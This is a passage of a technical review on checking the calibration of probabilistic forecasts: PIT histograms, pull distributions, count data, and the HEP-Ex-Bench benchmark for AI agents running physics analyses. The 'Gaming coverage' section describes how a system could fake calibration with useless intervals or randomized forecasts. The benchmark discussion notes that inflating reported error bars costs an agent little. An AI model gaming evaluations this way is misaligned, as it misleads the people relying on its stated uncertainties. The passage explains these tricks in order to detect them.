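| 0.95–1 | 10 | 41 | 4.1 |

Each bar's height is the share of outcomes in its cell divided by the cell's width, and every bar should have height 1 if the system is calibrated. An auditor who plotted the raw counts instead would see a hump even for the calibrated system.

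More quantiles make equal bins possible. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub requires 23 quantiles. These include every multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%, so they give 20 equal bins directly. Five quantiles can't give ten equal bins without further assumptions, because they leave the 10% quantile unknown.

In *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting*, Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025) fill such gaps by drawing straight lines between the known points of the CDF and adding exponential tails beyond the outermost quantiles. Each tail starts with the same density as the neighbouring segment. Both assumptions affect the PIT values. If a calibrated system has normal distributions but states only the five quantiles above, straight lines put 8.0%, 9.9%, 11.5%, 9.9% and 10.6% of outcomes in the lower five of ten bins, and the upper five mirror them. With thousands of questions, this pattern could be mistaken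 for slight underconfidence.

The assumed tail matters more for extreme outcomes. For silver, the exponential tail gives u = 0.006, and the normal distribution gave 0.015. The outcome is outside the central 98% interval with the exponential tail and inside it with the normal one, and we can't tell from the five quantiles which is right. Bracher and colleagues point out that guessing the tails would be hard to justify, and that the log score requires it. They add that with more than 50 US states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would have about one outcome a week outside its 98% intervals. Cell counts don't require guessing the tails, because these outcomes go into the end cells.

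An outcome can also equal a stated quantile, especially when counts are low. Bracher and colleagues suggest splitting such an outcome between the neighbouring bins, with half in each if it equals one quantile, and a quarter, a half and a quarter across three bins if it equals two. Ding and colleagues instead use the highest of the tied levels, which pushes PIT values upwards. Under their rule, a forecast that correctly sets every quantile of a solar farm's night-time output to zero gets a PIT value of 0.99.

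### A single interval

A central 90% interval gives only three cells (below, inside and above the interval), which should hold 5%, 90% and 5% of the outcomes. It doesn't show where outcomes fall within the interval, but the split of misses between the two sides is still useful. Over 200 questions, the biased system from the previous section, whose estimates are half a standard deviation too low, would have about 25 misses above its intervals and three below. An unbiased system whose stated standard deviations are 10% too small would have the same 86% coverage, but with about 14 misses on each side.

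If the distributions are normal, the auditor can estimate both faults from the two miss rates. Let L be the share of outcomes below the intervals and H the share above. With b for the bias and k for the ratio of the true to the stated standard deviation, as in the previous section,

k = 3.29 / (Φ⁻¹(1 − H) − Φ⁻¹(L)) and b = 1.645 − k·Φ⁻¹(1 − H).

The 25–3 split gives k = 0.99 and b = 0.5, and the 14–14 split gives k = 1.11 and b = 0. These estimates are rough because they depend on so few misses. With six misses below instead of three, the first pair would be k = 1.09 and b = 0.4.

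If the prompt also asks for a median, as the main prompt in QuantSightBench does, the middle cell splits into two that should each hold 45% of the outcomes. This makes a bias much easier to see, because the system with low estimates would have only about 62 of the 200 outcomes below its medians, instead of 100. The prompt should also specify that the bounds are the 5% and 95% quantiles. A system asked only for "a 90% interval" could put 2% of the probability below it and 8% above, and its misses would then split unevenly even if it were well calibrated.

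### Crossing quantiles and open-ended bounds

A system that states each quantile separately may put its 75% quantile below its median. No CDF fits such an answer, so an outcome between the two has no PIT value. The common fixes are to sort the quantiles or to replace the out-of-order ones with their average.

Both repairs, sorting and averaging, can change the result of the check. Ding and colleagues construct a repeating sequence of eight forecasts in which four outcomes lie at or below the stated medians and six at or below the stated 75% quantiles, as they should. In one of the eight forecasts, the stated median is above the stated 75% quantile and the outcome falls between them. Sorting these two quantiles changes the counts to three and seven. Averaging them makes one of the two counts wrong, and which one depends on whether the outcome is above or below the average. An auditor should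 therefore count the outcomes below each quantile as originally stated, report how often quantiles crossed, and use repaired answers only for the histogram.

An open-ended bound is a single quantile. If a system is 90% confident that the deficit will be at least 120 million ounces, then 120 million is its 10% quantile, not the 5% quantile that a central 90% interval would start from. This gives only two cells, below and above 120 million, so the auditor can't tell from the answer whether very high outcomes are too common. Similarly, if a system gives probabilities for ranges and the last one is "more than 200 million", the PIT value for an outcome of 260 million is known only to lie between F(200) and 1. The auditor shouldn't invent an upper limit to place it more precisely.

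### Counts, rounded values and point masses

Suppose a system forecasts the number of major hurricanes in a season using a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, with a mean of 2. Its CDF jumps at every whole number: F(0) = 0.135, F(1) = 0.406, F(2) = 0.677 and so on. F(y) can only take these values. Even if many such forecasts were correct, a ten-bin histogram of their F(y) values would have two bins that each held 27% of the outcomes and five that were empty.

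The **randomised PIT** spreads each outcome over its jump. Write F(y−) for the probability of a value strictly below y. Then

u = F(y−) + V[F(y) − F(y−)],

where V is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, use this definition. If there is one hurricane, u is a random number between 0.135 and 0.406. The system gave this outcome a probability of 0.271, which is also the length of the range. A correct forecaster's outcomes therefore land in each range as often as its length requires, and u is uniform.

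The drawback is that the histogram changes each time the auditor draws new random numbers. In *Predictive model assessment for count data* (2009), Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a **non-randomised PIT**, which divides each outcome among the bins in proportion to their overlap with its range. One hurricane adds 0.24 to the bin from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.37 to each of the next two bins and 0.02 to the bin from 0.4 to 0.5. In symbols, outcome i contributes the function

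Hᵢ(u) = (u − Fᵢ(yᵢ−)) / (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(yᵢ−))

within its range, 0 below it and 1 above it. The auditor averages these functions over all questions to get H̄. Bin j of J then has the height H̄(j/J) − H̄((j − 1)/J), as *Latent Gaussian dynamic factor modeling and forecasting for multivariate count time series* (2023) sets out. The result is the average of the histograms that all possible random draws would give. *Changing contribution of a shared neighbourhood pattern* (2026) applies this method to yearly counts of reported violence against women and girls in neighbourhoods of Medellín.

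The non-randomised version is better for a plot, but it doesn't produce a single PIT value for each question, which most tests of uniformity require. The R package scoringutils uses the non-randomised version by default. Its documentation page, *pit_histogram_sample*, has a misprint in the randomised formula, where the range starts at F(y) instead of F(y−). For a count of one hurricane, the printed formula would give values between 0.406 and 0.677.

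The same correction is necessary when a continuous distribution has a single **point mass**, such as a 40% chance of no rain. The tutorial for scores demonstrates this with a perfect forecaster of a quantity that can't fall below zero. For each case, it draws a mean from a standard normal distribution, adds standard normal noise to get the outcome, and replaces negative outcomes with zero. If the auditor uses F(y) and ignores the jump at zero, about 19% of the PIT values fall in the top tenth, and the forecaster seems to underpredict. This happens because F(y) is here the larger of two independent uniform numbers, and the chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If the auditor accounts for the jump, the histogram is flat.

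*Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall* (2017), a study of northern tropical Africa, handles dry days by drawing a random value between 0 and the stated probability of no rain.

Rounding can be treated similarly. If a system forecasts an unemployment rate with a mean of 4.2% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and the published rate is 4.3%, the unrounded rate could be anywhere from 4.25% to 4.35%, so the PIT value is between 0.69 and 0.93. Rounding matters much less when the stated standard deviation is many times the rounding unit.

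Spreading outcomes over their ranges also works for quantiles and intervals, so an auditor can combine different forms of answer in one histogram. But wide ranges carry little information. If a system gives a 95% probability to zero and the outcome is zero, the outcome is spread over almost the whole histogram. If a question set is full of such answers, its histogram will look nearly flat even if the system's other probabilities are poor.

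### Yes/no questions

A yes/no question has only two possible values. If "no" is coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, a system that gives "yes" a probability p has a CDF that jumps to 1 − p at 0 and to 1 at 1. The auditor therefore spreads a "no" evenly over the range from 0 to 1 − p and a "yes" evenly over the range from 1 − p to 1. If "yes" occurs with frequency q, the density of the PIT values is (1 − q)/(1 − p) in the lower range and q/p in the upper range. Both densities equal 1 if q = p.

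Suppose that half of a system's forecasts are 0.9 and the event happens 70% of the time, while the other half are 0.1 and it happens 30% of the time. The densities are:

| Range of u | Forecasts of 0.9 | Forecasts of 0.1 | All forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 | 1.89 |
| 0.1–0.9 | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.9–1 | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 | 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 1.89 |

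A ten-bin histogram would have 18.9% of the outcomes in each end bin and 7.8% in each of the others, a U shape typical of an overconfident system.

For numerical questions, errors on different groups of questions can cancel and leave the histogram flat. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proved that this can't happen with yes/no questions. If the PIT values are exactly uniform, events with a stated probability of p happen with frequency p, for every p the system uses. Errors can't cancel because an error at a stated probability of p creates a step in the density at u = 1 − p, and forecasts with other probabilities have their steps elsewhere. In the example, the forecasts of 0.9 cause the drop at 0.1 and the forecasts of 0.1 cause the rise at 0.9.

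The result is weaker than conditional calibration in the sense used here, because it groups questions only by their stated probability. For example, if a question set is half economics and half sports, and "yes" is right for 80% of the economics questions and 20% of the sports questions, a system that always answers 0.5 has uniform PIT values even though it is miscalibrated on each subject.

The proof also concerns the exact density, but a histogram with wide bins can hide steps in the density that are close together. Suppose that half the forecasts are 0.62 and come true 74.4% of the time, and the other half are 0.68 and come true 54.4% of the time. Every bin of a ten-bin histogram holds between 8.5% and 10.5% of the PIT values. A reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency against the stated probability, would show both errors directly and is the better plot for yes/no questions.

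With three possible outcomes, errors in different forecasts can again cancel out in the PIT histogram. In an example by Gneiting and Ranjan, half the forecasts assign the outcomes 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but the true probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. The other half assign 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but the true probabilities are 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. The density of the PIT values in the first group is 1.5 below u = 0.5 and 0.5 above it. In the second group, it is 0.5 below and 1.5 above, so the combined histogram is flat even though every forecast is wrong.

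## Pull distributions, or errors in units of stated uncertainty

When a system answers 150 ± 15 million ounces, an auditor can compute a PIT value only by assuming a shape for the distribution behind the error bar. The **pull** needs no such assumption. It is the stated value x minus the true value t, divided by the stated standard deviation σ:

z = (x − t) / σ.

For silver, the pull is z = (150 − 117.6) / 15 = 2.16, so the estimate was 2.16 stated standard deviations too high. If answers are calibrated, their pulls across a question set have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation, or **pull width**, of 1.

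The term comes from particle physics, where researchers test an analysis by running it on many simulated data sets whose true values they know. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Pulls* (Demortier and Lyons, 2008) explains several definitions of the pull, also called a stretch, and gives simulation methods for finding the pull distribution to expect in small samples. The expected width can differ from 1. For a normal curve fitted to five samples, the shortcut described earlier, it is about 1.55, because five samples sometimes happen to lie close together and make the curve too narrow. With 20 samples, it is 1.08.

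Some authors subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign. With the definition above, a positive mean pull means the estimates are too high.

### What the mean, the width and the tails show

The mean pull measures bias, and the pull width measures how the actual spread of the errors compares with the stated spread. The mean pull is −b and the pull width is k, where b is the bias and k is the spread ratio from the PIT formula. The table gives the mean pull, the pull width, and the share of large pulls for the five faults from the PIT table.

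| Fault | Mean pull | Pull width | Beyond ±1 | Beyond ±2 | Beyond ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal errors) | 0 | 1 | 31.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Stated SD half the true one | 0 | 2 | 61.7% | 31.7% | 13.4% |
| Stated SD double the true one | 0 | 0.5 | 4.6% | 0.01% | 0.0% |
| Outcomes half an SD high | −0.5 | 1 | 37.5% | 7.3% | 0.6% |
| Outcomes heavy-tailed | 0 | 1 | 18.2% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
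| Outcomes skewed upwards | 0 | 1 | 29.4% | 4.2% | 1.0% |

The last two faults leave the mean and the width unchanged, so an auditor has to look at the whole distribution of pulls to find them. In the heavy-tailed case, pulls beyond ±3 are five times as common as they should be. In the skewed case, every pull beyond ±2 is negative.

Many papers report only the **mean squared pull**, which should be 1. It equals the square of the mean pull plus the square of the pull width, so it can't separate bias from overconfidence. A bias of half a standard deviation gives 1.25, and an unbiased system that states standard deviations 10% too small gives 1.23. Reporting the mean and the width separates them, but only if all the questions share the same bias. In the earlier example, where the two halves of the question set have opposite biases, the mean pull is 0 and the width is 1.41, which again looks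 like overconfidence.

### Converting between pulls and PIT values

For a normal forecast,

u = Φ(−z).

The minus sign is needed because an estimate that is too high has a positive pull, while its outcome falls low in the stated distribution. The silver pull of 2.16 gives u = Φ(−2.16) = 0.015, as before. A pull width above 1 therefore corresponds to a U-shaped histogram and a width below 1 to a hump, while a negative mean pull makes the histogram rise to the right. Pulls preserve the size of a large miss, which PIT values lose in practice, since pulls of 10 and 100 both give a PIT value that is practically 0.

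If the stated distribution isn't normal, even a perfect forecaster's pulls won't be normal. For example, a system might correctly describe waiting times with an exponential distribution whose mean is 10 minutes. Its standard deviation is also 10 minutes, because the two are always equal in an exponential distribution. The pull can never exceed 1, since no wait is shorter than zero, but 1.8% of waits exceed 40 minutes and have pulls below −3, which is 14 times as many as in a normal distribution. The mean pull is still 0 and the width is still 1, but an auditor who counted pulls beyond ±3 would wrongly conclude that the system underestimates the chance of long waits.

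The remedy is to compute the PIT value u first and convert it to the normal scale with −Φ⁻¹(u). For a wait of 40 minutes, u is 0.982 and the converted value is −2.09 instead of −3. For any continuous forecast, the converted values follow a standard normal distribution whenever the PIT values are uniform. The conversion can't recover detail missing from the system's answer. If the outcome lies below all nine of a system's samples, u is somewhere between 0 and 0.1, and the converted value could be anything above 1.28.

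Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, argues that a set of error bars is calibrated if the pulls average 0 and their squares average 1, and disagrees with researchers who require the pulls to be normal. By his standard the heavy-tailed system in the table is calibrated, although its error bars contain 82% of outcomes rather than the 68% expected under a normal distribution.

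### When a few answers dominate

Squaring gives the largest pulls a great deal of influence over the mean. If 1,000 answers are calibrated except for one whose standard deviation is 100 times too small, that answer's squared pull will be about 10,000, which raises the mean squared pull from 1 to about 11. A standard deviation 100 times too large would lower the mean only to 0.999.

This happened in one of the data sets Pernot examined, which contains 5,905 machine learning predictions of how materials respond to stress. Its mean squared pull was 820, which he traced to five outlying errors. The root-mean-square error was 9% smaller than the root-mean-square stated uncertainty, so the errors were not large overall. At least one prediction must therefore have had a stated uncertainty no more than about 3% of the root-mean-square value. In another data set, the mean squared pull was 1.7 × 10²⁶,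 which only uncertainties of almost exactly zero could produce. Pernot attributes that data set's many zero or negative uncertainties to a correction procedure that didn't force them to be positive.

The usual confidence intervals don't protect against this. Pernot computed them with the bootstrap, which recalculates a statistic on many random resamples of the data. For the data set with a mean squared pull of 820, the interval was so wide that it included 1, so the predictions passed the check. He also simulated calibrated data sets of 5,000 answers each to see how often a 95% interval would include the correct value of 1. With normal errors, it did so 95% of the time, even when the stated uncertainties varied enormously from answer to answer. With heavy-tailed errors, the rate fell to as low as 65%, at which point the check would reject about a third of calibrated systems.

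An alternative is to compare the root-mean-square error with the root-mean-square stated uncertainty. This avoids dividing by tiny uncertainties, but it doesn't account for which uncertainty belongs to which error. If the right standard deviation is 1 for half the questions and 10 for the other half, a system that swaps the two still passes, even though its mean squared pull is about 50. The comparison is also sensitive to a few very large uncertainties. Pernot applied both checks to nine data sets from chemistry and materials science, and they led to different conclusions about calibration for five. He recommends the mean squared pull as the more reliable of the two, except for data sets where the squared pulls have a very heavy tail.

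An auditor can also use a measure of width that ignores extremes, such as half the distance between the 16% and 84% quantiles of the pulls. One bad answer in 1,000 barely changes it. But it measures something different from the standard deviation. For the heavy-tailed system in the table it is 0.69, which would suggest that the error bars are too wide. It is safest to report both widths and list the answers with the largest pulls.

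These problems also affect attempts to correct a system. Developers often multiply all the stated uncertainties by a constant that brings the mean squared pull to 1. In the example with 1,000 answers, one bad answer would make that constant 3.3, leaving the other 999 error bars more than three times too wide. Pernot considers prediction intervals or full distributions the most promising replacement for standard deviations when tails are heavy.

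### Which truth to compare with

A recorded outcome can contain measurement noise, and the auditor has to know whether the stated uncertainty was meant to include it. *Accurate Surrogate Amplitudes with Calibrated Uncertainties* (Bahl, Elmer et al., 2024) studies neural networks that predict squared amplitudes, numbers that determine how likely a particle collision is to have a given result. The networks save time by approximating slow, exact calculations. Because the exact values are known, the researchers could add artificial noise to the training data and check the networks against both the noisy and the noise-free values.

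They split the uncertainty into two parts. The **statistical** uncertainty is the part that would vanish with unlimited training data. The **systematic** uncertainty is what would remain, for instance because the data are noisy or the network is too small. Each part has its own pull:

systematic pull = (prediction − noisy value) / systematic uncertainty,

statistical pull = (prediction − noise-free value) / statistical uncertainty.

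Confusing the two can make a calibrated network look badly wrong. Suppose that the noise is 5%, the network's own predictions typically miss the noise-free value by 0.5%, and the network states both figures correctly. The pull widths are then:

| Stated uncertainty | Compared with noisy values | Compared with noise-free values |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (systematic) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5% (statistical) | 10 | 1.0 |

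The same choice arises with forecasts. The auditor should check a prediction of next month's published unemployment rate against the published figure. If the system instead estimates the true rate, and the published figure has a known standard error τ, the auditor should divide the difference between the estimate and the published figure by √(σ² + τ²).

That formula assumes the system didn't use the noisy measurement in its answer. If it did, its error and the measurement's error are correlated. Suppose a measurement gives 10 ± 2 and the system combines it with independent evidence of 13 ± 2 to get 11.5 ± 1.41. The answer differs from the measurement by 1.5, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(τ² − σ²) = √(4 − 2) = 1.41, so the pull is 1.06. Adding the variances would give a pull of 0.61 and make the system look too cautious.

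In the 2024 study, a single network trained to output its own uncertainty and a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its weights, both had well-calibrated systematic pulls at each noise level shown. But the Bayesian network's statistical uncertainty was too small by about a factor of two when it trained on the full data set.

Ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, had the opposite fault. Without added noise, their systematic pulls were too narrow, and became narrower as networks were added. Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* that averaging N predictions cancels some of their random errors, but averaging their N stated uncertainties leaves the uncertainty about as large as before. If all the errors were independent, the pull width would fall to 1/√N. Someone who asked a language model the same question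 repeatedly and averaged both the estimates and the error bars would have the same problem.

Dividing the averaged uncertainty by √N isn't a reliable fix, because the networks share some biases, which averaging doesn't remove. In the 2024 study, multiplying the ensemble's uncertainties by a fitted constant of 0.27 corrected the pull width. The later study instead trains another network to predict the uncertainty of the ensemble's average.

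Even a noise-free value can be wrong if its source is wrong. The 2026 study notes that a network can't detect a shift that affects all its training values equally, and pulls against those values won't reveal it either. In *Precision calibration of calorimeter signals in the ATLAS experiment*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2025) trained a network to estimate the energy that particles deposit in its detector, with an uncertainty for each estimate. The true energies came from a simulation, and the collaboration states that the network's uncertainties don't cover differences between the simulation and real data. Good pulls in simulation are therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting such error bars on real data.

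### HEP-Ex-Bench: agents that report measurements

*HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses pulls to score AI agents that carry out complete particle physics analyses. Comparing an agent's result with a published value is a weak test because the agent may recall the value from memory, such as the Higgs boson's mass of about 125 GeV. Most earlier benchmarks also ignored the stated uncertainties.

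The benchmark has four tasks, all based on simulated collisions in CMS, a detector at the Large Hadron Collider. In two of them, the agent measures properties of the Higgs boson, such as its mass, its width and how often collisions produce it. In the other two, it works out corrections to the detector's readings, for electrons and muons in one task and for jets (sprays of particles) in the other.

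The agent gets one simulated data set, called the public world, and a standard simulation of the detector. It has up to 7.5 hours and can search the web for methods. It must deliver a pipeline, a program that turns a data set into a measurement with an uncertainty. The evaluators then freeze the pipeline and run it offline on **sealed worlds**, new data sets with different hidden true values. For example, the Higgs boson might have a mass of 115 GeV, or it might not exist. The detector's response also varies between worlds, so the pipeline has to measure and correct for it each time.

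The two Higgs tasks use 40 and 30 sealed worlds, and the electron and muon task uses 10. For jets, the main text gives 10 worlds and the appendices give 32.

A single world would not be enough. In a simplified simulation with seven kinds of flawed analysis, one of them beat the expert analysis up to 35% of the time on a single world. This happened in at most about 3% of trials with ten worlds, and in fewer than 0.5% with twenty.

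### How the score treats uncertainty

The score compares each result with an expert analysis of the same world. It starts from the log score, which for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and pull z is

ln σ + z²/2 + ½ ln 2π.

For the expert analysis, Novák and colleagues replace z² by 1, the average for a calibrated analysis, so that the experts' good or bad luck in a given world doesn't affect the comparison. The expert's score is then ln σ_ref + ½ + ½ ln 2π. Subtracting it gives the agent's penalty in that world:

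Δ = ln(σ/σ_ref) + (z² − 1)/2.

The first term rewards smaller stated uncertainties, and the second penalizes large pulls. At the expert's precision, the penalty is 0 for a pull of 1, 1.5 for a pull of 2 and 4 for a pull of 3.

Because the log score is proper, an agent whose errors have a standard deviation of s does best on average by stating σ = s. The expected penalty is ln(σ/σ_ref) + (s²/σ² − 1)/2. Halving σ from s raises this penalty by 0.81, while doubling it raises the penalty by 0.32, so the score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

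A small bias is hard to see in one world but adds up over many. The score therefore includes a second term, based on the pull z★ of all the worlds' errors combined. If there are N worlds with equal stated uncertainties, z★ is √N times the mean pull. The total penalty is

Δ_p = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ + (z★² − 1)/(2N).

Suppose an otherwise calibrated agent overestimates the mass by 0.3σ in each of 40 worlds. The bias would not be noticeable in any single world, but z★ will be about 0.3 × √40 = 1.9. Although z★ grows with the number of worlds, dividing by 2N keeps the expected extra penalty at 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The first term already includes the same amount, so the second term doubles the penalty for a shared bias. Using more worlds helps by reducing the effect of chance on the result.

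The stated distribution for the Higgs production rate can be skewed, so the evaluators replace the normal formula with the density that the analysis gives to the true value. They derive the pull for the shared-bias term from how much lower the density is at the true value than at its peak. This matches the ordinary pull for a normal curve, but for skewed curves it needn't average 0, even if the analysis is calibrated. With the exponential forecasts described earlier, it would always be negative. The shared-bias term could therefore penalize a strongly skewed but correct analysis for a bias it doesn't have.

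The final score is exp(−2Δ), divided by the expert's own score on the same worlds. If the stated uncertainties are accurate, the score is exp(−2 ln(σ/σ_ref)) = (σ_ref/σ)². Precision improves with the square root of the amount of data, so a score of 50% means the agent did as well as the expert analysis would with half the data. Over many worlds, an agent that matched the expert's accuracy but halved its stated uncertainties would score about 20%, and one that doubled them would score about 53%.

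Smaller penalties cover other aspects of the analysis, such as whether its statistical model fits the data and how long the pipeline takes. If a pipeline fails on a world, the evaluators score it as if it had reported a standard value with a very wide uncertainty.

To test the scoring, Novák and colleagues submitted deliberately flawed versions of the expert analysis. On the Higgs mass task, a version that reported a memorized value scored less than 1%, and one that understated its uncertainties scored 34%. A version that overstated them threefold still scored 88%, whereas the formula above would give about 27%. This is probably because the evaluators calculate the penalty by refitting the submitted statistical model and use the reported numbers only for a separate consistency check, so an agent that only inflates the error bar in its report loses little.

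### What the benchmark found

Novák and colleagues tested eleven models with three prompts, which ranged from a bare statement of the task to a detailed expert plan. Each model had three attempts with each prompt, for a total of 99 sessions per task. Averaged over the four tasks, Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the expert score, GPT 6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%. No open-weight model exceeded 10%. The five leading models did no better with the expert plan than with the intermediate prompt.

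Results varied widely between sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 49% on the Higgs mass task, but its best session reached 89%. Nine sessions per model and task are too few to rank models whose scores are close.

The agents often stated uncertainties as small as the experts', but theirs were less often accurate. Among the six best models' sessions that scored at least 10%, pulls were too large far more often than too small. In many sessions, especially those on jets, the agents stated smaller uncertainties than the expert analysis, but on average their larger pulls lowered their scores more than the smaller uncertainties raised them.

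This is good evidence that the agents' error bars were usually too small for their actual errors, but it doesn't establish why. The comparison uses the mean squared pull, which either bias or understated uncertainty can raise. An agent might estimate random errors correctly and still miss a detector effect that shifts all its results. Novák and colleagues plot the mean pull and the pull width separately for the best Higgs mass session of each model and prompt, which makes it possible to distinguish bias from understated uncertainty. With 40 worlds, a pull width is uncertain by about 0.11, so the plot can reveal only fairly large faults in a single session.

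On the jet task, six sessions scored above the expert analysis, all by Gemini 4 Argon. Their corrections were about as close to the truth as the experts', and their stated uncertainties were about half as large. In these worlds, the smaller uncertainties were more accurate. But the experts had widened their uncertainties mainly to allow for errors in the physics simulation, and the sealed worlds hardly vary the physics. On real data, where the simulation may be wrong, the experts' caution could be justified. Novák and colleagues propose building future worlds with different simulation programs, which would test this directly.

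## What a flat histogram can hide

A system can give the wrong distribution for every question and still have a flat PIT histogram, because errors on different questions can cancel out. Such a system is probabilistically calibrated but not conditionally calibrated.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) discusses a requirement of intermediate strength called **auto-calibration**. A system is auto-calibrated if, across all the questions it answers with the same distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. This is the strongest requirement that uses only forecasts and outcomes. Conditional calibration also uses other information about the questions, such as their topics.

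Stronger forms of calibration are harder to check. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check on numerical questions, where a system may never state the same distribution twice. Weaker checks, even combined, can't establish auto-calibration. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives six different forecasts, all wrong, yet passes almost every weaker check in their hierarchy.

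### Three forecasters who pass

Gneiting and colleagues compared four imaginary forecasters. For each question, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution and then drew the outcome from N(μ, 1), a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ represents everything that anyone could know in advance, such as the current state of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster states N(μ, 1). The other three are:

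- **The long-run forecaster** ignores μ and always states N(0, 2), the distribution of all the outcomes taken together.
- **Hamill's forecaster** picks at random between N(μ − ½, 1), N(μ + ½, 1) and N(μ, 1.69), so each forecast is half a unit low, half a unit high or too wide.
- **The unfocused forecaster** states an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1), where τ is 1 or −1 at random.

In a simulation with 10,000 questions, all four histograms looked flat. The scores and the widths of the intervals differed:

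| Forecaster | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width of 90% intervals | Mean log score | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Long-run | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |

The long-run forecaster is even auto-calibrated, since it always gives the same forecast and the outcomes as a whole match it. Its fault is ignoring available information. Dey, Zhao and colleagues (2022) warn in *Conditionally Calibrated Predictive Distributions by Probability-Probability Map* that a machine learning model can also have uniform PIT values while ignoring its input completely.

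Hamill's forecaster has slightly uneven PIT values. The long-run share at or below p is

⅓[Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ½) + Φ(1.3 Φ⁻¹(p)) + Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ½)],

which differs from p by at most 0.0032. The low and high forecasts together produce a U, and the wide ones produce a hump that almost exactly fills it in. Every bin of a ten-bin histogram holds between 9.7% and 10.2% of the outcomes, and it would take tens of thousands of questions to distinguish this from a flat histogram.

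For the unfocused forecaster, the cancellation is exact. With values measured relative to μ, let q be the p quantile of the stated distribution when τ = 1, so that ½[Φ(q) + Φ(q − 1)] = p. When τ = −1, the distribution has the same shape but lies one unit lower, so its p quantile is q − 1. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probabilities Φ(q) and Φ(q − 1), which average to p. Yet when τ = 1, the lowest of ten bins holds 17.4% of outcomes and the highest holds 2.6%, and when τ = −1 these shares are reversed.

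Gneiting and colleagues call these forecasters caricatures, but add that such conditional biases are common in practice. They suggest also comparing the average of all the stated CDFs with the distribution of the outcomes. This reveals the unfocused forecaster, whose average forecast has a variance of 2.5 when the outcomes' variance is 2, but not the long-run forecaster. The comparison also requires outcomes in comparable units, so it would not work for a set that mixes silver deficits with city populations. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues similarly compare the quantiles of forecasts and observations, and recommend doing this together with the rank histogram.

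### Cancellation in other summaries

Pull widths can hide errors in the same way. Suppose the pulls have a mean of 0 on every half of the question set, but a variance of 1.75 on the first half and 0.25 on the second. The pooled variance and the pull width are both 1, but the stated standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.32 on the first half and twice as large as they should be on the second. If the errors are normal, the 90% intervals cover 79% of outcomes on the first half and 99.9% on the second, which averages to 89%. The PIT histogram does show that something is wrong here, because the middle two bins each hold 13.5% of the outcomes instead of 10%.

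The variance of the PIT values can also mislead when checked alone. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Strähl and Ziegel, 2015) gives an example in which the variance is exactly 1/12, as it would be for a uniform distribution, although the PIT values are far from uniform. After conversion to the normal scale, their variance is 1.92 instead of 1. The mean PIT value is 0.73 instead of 0.5, so an auditor who also checked the mean would notice the fault.

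A system that forecasts several related quantities can have a flat histogram for each but be wrong about how they vary together. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* notes that histograms for combinations of the quantities may not be flat in that case. For example, suppose two quantities each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A system that states the right distribution for each but treats them as independent gives their sum a variance of 2. The true variance is 3.6, so the pull width for the sum is 1.34. An auditor can find this error by checking sums or differences as additional questions.

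### Gaming coverage

Coverage is easy to game. A system could answer "between minus infinity and infinity" on 90% of the questions and "exactly −1" on the other 10%, where −1 is impossible. Its 90% intervals would have exactly 90% coverage, but none would be useful. Less blatantly, a system could state intervals that are much too wide on most questions and much too narrow on the rest.

A system can also game the whole PIT histogram. For each question, it can draw a number v uniformly at random between 0 and 1, then assign probability v to a value far below any plausible outcome and 1 − v to a value far above. Any outcome y between those two values gives F(y) = v, so the PIT values are uniformly distributed even though the system put no probability near the outcomes.

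A proper score penalizes both tricks. The infinite intervals have an infinite Winkler score. If the system used the random trick on the silver question, with the two values at 0 and 1,000 million ounces, its CRPS would average 333 million ounces over the possible values of v. The ordinary forecast from the first section scored 24.1 million ounces, even though its 90% interval missed the outcome. An auditor should report a proper score next to the histogram and compare it with the score of a simple reference, such as the long-run forecaster. A system with a flat histogram that scores no better than this reference has not shown that it can tell questions apart.

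Choosing the forecaster with the narrowest distributions among those with flat histograms is also unreliable. Gneiting and colleagues construct cases in which a forecaster with uniform PIT values states narrower distributions than the ideal forecaster, which states the true ones. Suppose the outcomes are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on half the questions and 0.25 on the other half. On the first half, the forecaster states an equal mixture of normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. On the second half, it uses standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.25 instead. Its pooled PIT values are exactly uniform, even though it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second. Its average stated variance is 0.39, while the true average is 0.53. A strictly proper score would favour the ideal forecaster on average.

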